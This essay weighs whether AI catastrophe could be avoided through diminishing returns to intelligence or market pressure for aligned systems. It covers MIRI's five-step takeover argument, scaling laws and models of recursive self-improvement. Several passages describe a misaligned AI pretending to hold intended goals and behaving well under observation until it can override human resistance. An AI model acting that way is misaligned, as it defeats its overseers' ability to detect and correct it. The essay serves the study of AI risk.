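# Could AI catastrophe be avoided without first solving alignment? Diminishing returns to intelligence and market demand for aligned systems

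## What is the argument for AI catastrophe, and which of its steps do the hopeful arguments deny?

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its operators intend, and misaligned otherwise. In today's chatbots, misalignment mostly causes nuisances such as flattery or invented facts. Researchers worry about it mainly because of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of them argue that a misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

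In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine smarter than its designers could design a still smarter one, which could do the same again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the dangers of such machines at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The obvious remedy is to solve alignment first, by finding a method reliable enough for a superintelligence before anyone builds one, but nobody has such a method today.

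Many people nevertheless expect advanced AI to go well. Some think extra intelligence will bring diminishing returns, so no AI will gain overwhelming power. Others think misaligned AI will be a poor product, so companies will have to align their systems to sell them. Each group rejects a different part of the argument for catastrophe.

### The argument in five steps

1. Somebody builds AI that is far more capable than people.
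2. That AI pursues goals of its own.
3. Those goals differ from ours.
4. Its capability lets it override human resistance.
5. People do not notice and correct the problem in time.

If any one of these five steps is false, AI won't cause catastrophe in this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for two decades, defends all five. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in February 2025, puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene soon and forcefully. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Grace (2022) looked for flaws in a similar argument. She found enough to doubt that disaster is overwhelmingly likely, but still considered the risk a reasonable concern.

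**AI far more capable than people.** MIRI's researchers think AI's capabilities have no ceiling at the human level. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. AI can also help design its successors, which is Good's loop. Go favours machines because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. The hardware comparison applies more widely, but it is better evidence for faster thinking than for better thinking.

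Grace accepts that a feedback loop exists and asks how fast it runs. Technology has always helped people to improve technology, mostly without an explosion. Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that if progress tapers off short of superintelligence, the remaining steps of the argument never apply. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claimed that all recent progress had come from human researchers and rising spending. That claim was easier to defend in November 2025 than it is now. A year later METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the use of AI in their development, according to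 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report. Anthropic's staff also told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, which falls short of a machine redesigning itself.

**Goals of its own.** As MIRI uses the word, an AI has a goal if it keeps acting on the world in ways that produce a particular long-term result, even if it has no feelings or wishes. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, finding another plan when its opponent blocks the first. MIRI's researchers think that any system able to carry out long projects full of surprises must work in the same way, and customers want AI for long projects. A person who might switch off such a system is an obstacle to its goal, and money, hardware and influence are useful for almost any goal.

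Grace replies that goal-directedness comes in degrees. She imagines a thermostat, then one that also works the windows, and at the far end a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A modest goal becomes a reason to control everything only towards that far end. Buyers have reason to stop well before it, because a system that looks for strange ways to reach its target will cause its owner problems long before it threatens humanity. It is unclear whether AI can do months of difficult work without the persistence that makes Stockfish hard to stop. MIRI's researchers cite OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead than earlier models and also acted more persistently. That fits their view that the two go together, but a single model cannot show that they must.

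**Goals that differ from ours.** Developers build a modern AI by training a neural network on examples and rewarding the behaviour they like. They do not write its goals directly, and they have little means of inspecting what has formed inside. MIRI's researchers compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to food until people invented junk food. The researchers expect trained AI to pick up similar stand-ins for the intended goals, and expect the two to diverge as the AI grows more capable.

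Grace counters that an AI's goals need only be close enough to human values. Humans differ in their values, and most could live in a world shaped by someone else's. Machine learning also gets remarkably close to its targets. For example, image generators learned to draw human faces without omitting features such as the nose. Grace adds that an AI whose goals reach only a few weeks ahead has little reason to take over the world.

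The comparison with faces leaves out the main difficulty, which is that an AI might know human values thoroughly, pass any test on them, and still act on something else. This difficulty doesn't arise with faces, because drawing them is all anyone wants the program to do. Grace acknowledges that if training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals, its real goals could be almost anything.

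**The power to override resistance.** As a lower bound on superintelligence, MIRI's researchers picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, doing about two hundred years of thinking a week. They concede that experiments would not speed up to match, but they expect the scientists to plan carefully and run fewer of them.

Grace doubts that human power comes from individual brilliance. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American can draw on knowledge, tools and cooperation built up over many lifetimes. The Manhattan Project still took some hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive. An IQ of 130 is associated with very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra earnings.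 Some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. AI would also face people with AI tools of their own, which would narrow the gap further.

These points are strongest when applied to a single system somewhat cleverer than the cleverest person, which is what Grace means by "superhuman". They are weaker when applied to huge numbers of copies working together, and she says herself that AI with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) contends that earlier work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Basing the argument on the total amount of machine thinking, rather than the intelligence of one machine, is one such change.

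**Failure to notice and correct.** A superintelligence with bad goals would have strong reason to behave well until it could act on them without being stopped. MIRI's researchers conclude that tests in which an AI has no real chance to take over reveal little about what it would do if it had one. Even discovering the bad goals might not be enough, because a cautious company could stop while its rivals carried on, and an economy that had come to depend on AI would suffer heavy losses if it switched AI off.

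Much depends on how quickly AI goes from near-human to superhuman. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The problem* objected that MIRI's case effectively assumes this happens very fast, and suggested there might be a three-year window for work on near-human systems. Grace describes a still slower course, in which advanced AI at first does only a tiny share of the world's thinking and takes several decades to do most of it, so people get long practice in checking its attempts to gain power. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says they leave three questions unsettled: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a takeover would succeed.

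Grace objects to the argument as a whole, suggesting that most of it also applies to corporations. They pursue goals that are not quite ours, and they can do things that no individual can. People suffer real harm from corporations but do not expect them to cause extinction. Corporations do differ from the AI in the argument, since they consist of people and are neither very coherent nor vastly intelligent. But anyone who relies on those differences has to show that AI will lack the restraints that corporations have.

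### Where the two hopes break the chain

People who expect diminishing returns to prevent catastrophe reject step 1 or step 4. Returns diminish when each further unit of an input adds less output than the one before. If research effort yields ever smaller gains in capability, AI may never get far beyond people. If it does, but the added intelligence gives it little more power over events, it may still be unable to override human resistance. In either case, the AI could have bad goals of its own, but people would live alongside it much as they live alongside corporations and criminals, because it could not overpower them. Avoiding catastrophe this way may not require alignment at all.

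The market argument sets no limit on how powerful AI can become, and its supporters reject step 3 or step 5. Customers want products that do what they ask, so a company that hopes to sell AI has to give it goals close to its customers' goals. If the company gets this wrong at first, complaints and lost sales force it to fix the problem. Grace adds that a slightly misaligned AI does its job less well, and that an AI whose alignment nobody can verify is a risky purchase even if nothing is wrong with it.

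The market argument still ends in aligned AI. Unlike MIRI, its supporters expect companies to produce alignment as a by-product of making things that sell, with no need for a solution in advance. They therefore have to answer MIRI's point that an AI may behave well only while it is observed, since customers can only punish faults they can see. Someone who argues from diminishing returns can concede that point and still hold that the AI would lose a conflict with humans.

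The two hopes can also work together. Each round of market correction takes time, because a company has to release a system, hear complaints, repair it and release it again. Slower progress in capability allows more of these rounds before anyone builds an AI that people could not stop.

Even if a step in the argument for catastrophe fails, AI would not be safe in every respect. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the basic danger comes from the power superintelligence would confer and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes control. An obedient AI could help its owner build a weapon. Market demand for obedient AI offers no protection against that, but diminishing returns to intelligence would offer some if they kept the AI from being much help.

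### How capable AI is now

METR measures a model by the length of task it completes about half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In March 2026, Cotra put this length at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published its latest update on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks of about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle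 games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 in the standard set-up (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and 99.9 per cent in one adapted to the provider (EconoTimes, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*). Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that the tasks AI can handle in real research are far shorter than the benchmarks imply (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

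## What would it mean for intelligence to have diminishing returns?

"Diminishing returns to intelligence" can mean three things. The first is that each additional unit of computing power, data or research effort adds less capability than the last. The second is that each gain in capability helps less in building better AI. The third is that each gain achieves less in the world, whether in money, discoveries or victories over opponents. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

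Computing power has already grown far more than the benefits people get from it. In a series of posts for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ed Felten observed that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades without making people ten billion times happier. People want computers for other ends, such as better health, and each doubling of computing power improves health only a little.

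Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), thinks developers pay steeply rising prices for each improvement in an AI's measured quality, but that revenue may grow much faster than quality. A program that earns little because it is slightly too unreliable to replace an accountant might earn an accountant's salary after a small improvement. If revenue climbs fast enough, each extra dollar of training brings in more than the last, even though it buys less quality.

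The distinction matters because the claims bear on different steps of the argument for catastrophe. Returns from resources to capability bear on step 1, and returns from capability to results bear on step 4. Returns from capability to research determine how much AI can speed up its own development.

### The shapes a curve can take

Economists measure returns by elasticity, the percentage change in output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the others held fixed. If one per cent more computing power raises output by half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is the same at every scale, output follows a power law and is proportional to input^e, where the exponent e is the elasticity. Doubling the output then takes 2^(1/e) times the input. Naam's examples, from October 2026, are 4 times the input at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1.

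An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and an exponent above 1 gives increasing returns. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in the input adds the same amount of output, so the elasticity keeps falling. On a saturating curve, output approaches a ceiling. The table shows how far the curves diverge if each starts with an output of 1.

| Curve | Input × 10 | Input × 1,000 | Input × 1,000,000 |
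|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Logarithmic, adding 1 per tenfold increase | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Saturating at 2, halving the gap per tenfold increase | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.98 |

All of these curves except the first have diminishing returns, but a millionfold increase in input multiplies output by a thousand on one of them and nearly doubles it on another. Somebody with noisy data from the lower range could also easily mistake one curve for another. A power law with exponent 0.2 and the logarithmic curve reach almost the same output after a thousandfold increase in input, but after a millionfold increase the power law is more than twice as high.

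Real data seldom give a clean estimate of elasticity. Naam reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Those figures fit an exponent of about 0.1. But the definition requires the other inputs to stay fixed, and a shortage of hardware could have limited the number of experiments no matter how much the AI helped. The count also doesn't measure whether the experiments got better.

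Diminishing returns need not slow progress from one year to the next. If returns are logarithmic and developers multiply their inputs by ten every year, capability rises by the same amount every year. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives the example of Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. It held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, because companies spent vastly more on researchers and equipment. Thorstad considers this unsustainable. Progress in AI would likewise slow once developers could no longer multiply their budgets.

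### Intelligence has no natural unit

Plotting the returns to intelligence requires putting a number on intelligence, and there is no agreed way to do that. This is a problem even in chess, where skill is unusually easy to measure. Felten's graph for Princeton CITP shows the best programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill. It rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and the performance of algorithms improved exponentially. Felten concluded that exponential growth in the inputs had produced only linear growth in skill. Some readers objected, as he reported in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), that a linear gain in Elo is really an exponential gain in quality.

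Both descriptions fit the definition of Elo. A player who is d points ahead has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win, so a lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or an expected score of 64 per cent. Suppose a program starts level with a human champion and gains 400 points in each of two decades, while the champion's rating stays the same. The program's rating rises linearly. Its odds grow exponentially, from 1 to 10 to 100. Its expected score goes from 50 to 91 to 99 per cent, so it levels off towards 100 per cent.

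The elasticity also depends on the unit. If the rating rises with the logarithm of computing power, the odds follow a power law in computing power. If chess were a model of conflict between AI and people, the flattening of the last curve would not be reassuring, because the curve flattens only once the weaker side almost never wins.

Error rates behave similarly. An AI that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of finishing about 693. An increase in accuracy of less than one percentage point therefore lets the AI do a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

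The leading measures of AI progress disagree in this way. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares METR's time horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks. AI progress is linear on the index but exponential when measured in METR's hours. According to the essay, this is because a model's time horizon is roughly ten raised to a multiple of its total score on METR's tasks, so each equal gain in score multiplies the time horizon by about the same factor.

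If hours were the true unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the time horizon, would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. That is hard to believe, but its implausibility doesn't prove that the straight line is right. The essay suggests that it might be better to stop treating AI capability as a single quantity, or to wait for a theory that does for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature.

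Because intelligence has no agreed unit, the slope of a benchmark curve cannot show either that intelligence is running out of uses or that it is exploding. Thorstad discusses the claim that artificial intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for that to be both true and important. Doubling every two years for fifty years, as Moore's law describes for hardware, gives the same number. It is safer to choose a unit that fits the question, such as experiments completed or conflicts won, and to state it.

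### What developers get for more computing power

The best evidence of diminishing returns from resources to capability comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The usual measure of performance is loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Forethought's Ord works through the graphs that OpenAI published in 2020, where halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much computing power. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the computing power needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The data needed grows as the 11th power, and the size of the model as the 13th.

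Ord finds poor returns elsewhere too. OpenAI used about 70 times as much computing power for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4. Its o1 model improved on competition mathematics by roughly the same amount each time OpenAI multiplied the computing power for training or for answering by a given factor. Better algorithms had been cutting the computing power needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but Ord thinks they didn't change the steepness of the curve relating computing power to performance.

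Progress over time fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rise in the best score on its index at about 15 points a year, and Epoch's figures from September 2026 put it at 14. Ord cites estimates that the computing power behind leading models grew fourfold a year. Together with the threefold gain from algorithms, this made effective computing power grow about twelvefold a year. The best score therefore rose some 13 or 14 points for each tenfold increase in effective computing power. This figure is rough because the estimates cover different periods, but it suggests a roughly logarithmic curve.

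Epoch also found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. On a fixed logarithmic curve, it would rise that much faster only if developers had begun to multiply their inputs much faster. Otherwise, they must have found methods with better returns.

Each extra unit of computing power reduces loss less and adds fewer benchmark points than the last. This describes current methods and sets no limit on intelligence. Ord himself points out that people achieve general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so much more efficient ways of learning must exist. If somebody found one and ran it in today's data centres, capability might jump.

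### Chollet's upper bound

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the original ARC puzzles, thinks intelligence itself has a limit. He published an essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, in November 2017. He returned to the subject in March 2026 in a series of posts, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion.

In the posts, Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio. In a 2019 paper, he defined it as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill, allowing for what the system knew at the start and how unfamiliar the new tasks are. This efficiency has a maximum because no learner can get more out of its data than the data contain. Near the maximum, improvement brings very little. Chollet compares it to "making the ball rounder" when the ball is already almost a sphere. He thinks clever humans are close to the maximum, though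 not quite at it. Machines will have faster processing and perfect memory, but people can mostly get those advantages too by using tools.

There probably is an upper bound of this kind, but it is much less clear that people are near it, and Chollet's posts don't measure the distance. Yudkowsky had already answered the 2017 essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where he objects to inferring that whatever is bounded must be harmless. He gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill someone wearing a flameproof suit.

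Even if a machine could learn only as efficiently as a person, it could still read far more than any person, and its owner could run many copies of it. Smith thinks this could matter a great deal even if no single AI ever becomes much cleverer than a human. People on a team have to put what they know into words before others can use it, whereas an AI can find patterns in huge amounts of data without simplifying them first.

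Naam is less impressed by large numbers of agents. In the few experiments that exist, adding agents helped solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems were logarithmic or worse. He cautions that the data are thin and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

In the 2017 essay, Chollet argued instead that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that people's environment now holds them back more than their brains do. His evidence was that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain design, so we can learn little from the differences between them about what other designs could do. He argues that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that was no reason to think humans never would.

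Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and became far better than any human. He says no human could have reinvented the game's accumulated knowledge alone and then beaten the masters. The example shows that the best human performance need not be the limit. It is weaker evidence against Chollet's point about the environment, because a Go program can play millions of practice games inside a computer, while a drug researcher has no similar substitute for testing on patients.

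Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem in computer science, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answers that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds without patterns, and that our world has many patterns.

He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. A predictor that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does well with only one kind of coin. A second predictor uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails that is about two-thirds, and the rule soon gets close to the right answer for any fixed bias. A human does better still by noticing repeating sequences such as heads, tails, tails. Each predictor does well with more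 kinds of coin than the one before. This gives "more general" a meaning, but it only ranks the predictors and doesn't measure how far apart they are, so it can't settle whether returns diminish.

### Had evolution already reached the limit?

Another argument for diminishing returns is based on human evolution. Humans dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, so natural selection should have kept favouring cleverer humans for as long as extra intelligence was worth having. Human brains stopped growing, so the returns must have run out somewhere near our level.

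But brains may have stopped growing for other reasons. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and the birth canal limits its size. AI developers face neither constraint, although electricity and chips cost money.

Evolution is also a poor guide to how well a bigger brain would think, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes the cognitive return, which is how much better a larger brain thinks, from the fitness return, which is how many more descendants the better thinking brings. The two can differ widely. John von Neumann had only one child, and a hunter who can already outwit every deer gains nothing by getting better at it. Brains will stop evolving to be larger when the body benefits more from using energy elsewhere, such as on the immune system, even if a larger brain would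 think much better.

Yudkowsky then uses evolution to argue the other way. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with less energy, and more thinking brought little further benefit, the brain should shrink, just as people with enough light spend less on lighting when they switch to efficient bulbs. During human evolution, however, brains became more efficient and grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that larger brains must have kept producing better thinking, and that better thinking must have kept bringing benefits.

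This shows that returns had not collapsed during most of that history, but Yudkowsky admits that it reveals very little about their size. He also accepts that one of the two returns may have levelled off in recent evolutionary time. The birth canal cannot fully explain why brain size stopped increasing, because some people with larger than average heads were born safely and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

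His second piece of evidence is timing. If each advance in intelligence had been far harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that the first step may have brought a much larger gain in intelligence. He replies that the record of tools, campfires and throat shapes looks steady or slightly accelerating to him, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. Natural selection may also have favoured intelligence more strongly over time, which could have hidden some decline in the returns.

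His third argument is that if returns to intelligence diminished steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has a poison good enough to dominate the rest, but only one species builds cities. But humans also have language and large populations, which allow knowledge to build up over generations. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody knows how much of humans' success comes from those advantages and how much from the individual brain. The more that comes from accumulated knowledge, the weaker the case that better brains alone would keep producing comparable gains.

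He gives another reason to doubt that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they do science with brains that evolved for quite different problems. It would be a strange coincidence if intelligence became much harder to improve just above the level those brains happen to reach. This is a good reason not to assume a barrier at the human level, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to go beyond that level. Evolution got from apes to humans with a brain about four times as large and better wired, whereas OpenAI needed about 70 times as much computing power for each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

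## Do diminishing returns stop AI from improving itself ever faster?

I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky expected a jump within weeks or hours to an AI that could soon produce technology that would take humans decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the mathematics of such an explosion.

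Even if each machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion is not certain, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In his posts for Princeton CITP, Felten gives an example in which machines design all their own successors, but the speed of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then grows over time T roughly as T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, so no explosion follows.

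Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's inference for the same reason. They ask instead whether AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware (self-sustaining acceleration). That depends on whether AI adds to research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### When growth speeds up

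Most work on this question starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then

progress in A = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

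Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues note that this matches the history of industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Good's conclusion requires both full automation and λ greater than β, and the first doesn't guarantee the second.

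The table takes λ = 0.6 and supposes that the first doubling of A takes six months.

| β | Change in the growth rate with each doubling of A | Time for A to grow a thousandfold | Time for A to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up about 7% | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.6 | none | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.9 | down about 19% | 15 years | 136 years |

In the first row, A would reach infinity after about seven and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. A formula can fit well for a long time and then fail as the real process nears a limit. But modest differences in β, which nobody can measure precisely, determine whether the millionfold improvement takes six years or more than a century.

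Ord also thinks the power-law form of the equation makes infinite growth look more likely than it is. If progress were proportional to A × log A, growth would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity. Each round of improvement also takes time, because the next system has to be designed, trained and put to work. Capability can head towards infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shrink towards zero length. If each round takes at least a month, say, no improvement per round is big enough to do this. Ord expects a period of very rapid progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the cycle, though a great deal could happen before then.

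The derivation accounts only for the number of AI researchers and holds their quality fixed. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

### How strong is the loop?

The condition that λ exceeds β means that the return to software research, λ/β, exceeds 1. With a return of 1.2, each doubling of the total research done so far produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency. Economists usually estimate the return by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

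Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates. Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 from computer chess, Davidson and Houlden got 1.2 from computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill got 1.89 from language models. The range around Davidson and Houlden's figure runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for either a quick fizzle or a sharp acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025), writing for Forethought, put the return between 1 and 4, a range that favours an explosion more than most because none of it lies below the threshold.

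Another favourable assumption comes from Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2026). According to Naam, they assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which means a λ of about 1.4 in Jones's formula. Jones's λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. With a λ of 1.4, they would instead help each other enough that a team twice the size would achieve more than twice as much. Growth would then speed up unless β were above 1.4.

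Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop as it works now, while people still direct the research. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past trends, one more point has required about 15 per cent more effective computing power, which a developer can get from more chips or better software. The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year while research staff and computing power for experiments have also tripled, so the return to research is about 1, meaning that 15 per cent better software takes about 15 per cent more research. For the loop to sustain itself, each point gained must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

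Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9 per cent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

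Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only people's own work, and research depends on chips too, so total research must have grown by less. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and recent points have probably brought more than early ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

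Tadepalli objects that Jones's model treats enough weak researchers as a match for any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many necessary tasks, some of which only humans can do. AI then has to improve in two ways. Its capability, the share of tasks it can do, has to grow, or the tasks left to humans will slow down the research. Its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power, also has to grow, or a fixed stock of chips will provide less computing power for each task as AI takes on more of them.

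He calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times cheaper to run at a given level of performance, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and assumes that each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60 per cent of the research work humans still do. After he removes the part of the trend that came from more computing power, the capability return is 3.45.

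Taken at face value, those numbers produce an explosion, but the efficiency return is so close to 1 that small errors could reverse the result. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and 49 per cent produced an explosion. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The result depends most on how fast AI gets cheaper to run. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where this rate was slowest, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth where it was fastest. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

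Naam's estimate is the most sceptical. In September 2026 he concluded that the loop has 10 to 20 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself, compared with about 60 per cent based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Naam calls his calculation tentative and says better data could change it.

Much of a gap like this can come from the choice of what to count as research. If Cunningham and colleagues had used the 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher at OpenAI instead of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the gain over the same 16 points would have been about 3 per cent per point, or a fifth of what the loop needs. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different companies and periods. The number of experiments probably understates progress, and staff surveys probably overstate it.

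The estimates also describe different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson start with AI that already does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure AI that helps people do it. In the simple model, their return of about 1 would put a fully automated loop almost exactly at the threshold. A loop that is too weak today could therefore become self-sustaining as AI takes over more of the work. Naam doubts this, because even AI that did all the research would face the same diminishing returns.

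### Chips, judgement and data

In the simple model, research grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers also have to test their ideas, and in machine learning that takes chips. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work besides the final training of its products. If AI researchers multiplied while the stock of chips stayed the same, many of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

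In the extreme case, research effort would depend only on chips, and adding AI researchers would contribute nothing. The growth rate would then be proportional to A^(−β), as it is with a fixed human workforce. Even with the favourable value β = 0.5, each doubling of A would cut the growth rate by about 29 per cent. The real constraint is probably looser, because better software also makes many experiments cheaper. One study tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so 49 per cent is probably too high if this bottleneck is severe.

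Some improvements may also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms make no difference until the developer buys more chips.

Human judgement is another bottleneck. Naam points out that even on real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's published figures show its models succeeding without help only 86 per cent of the time. The longest tasks they could do alone with 80 per cent reliability were about 15 minutes, whereas Claude Mythos Preview reached that reliability on three-hour tasks in METR's coding tests. OpenAI's results for July 2026 were similar to its average for the first seven months of the year. Tadepalli takes the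 growth of AI's research capability from METR's tests, so his estimate of 3.45 is too high if AI is improving more slowly at real research than on those tests.

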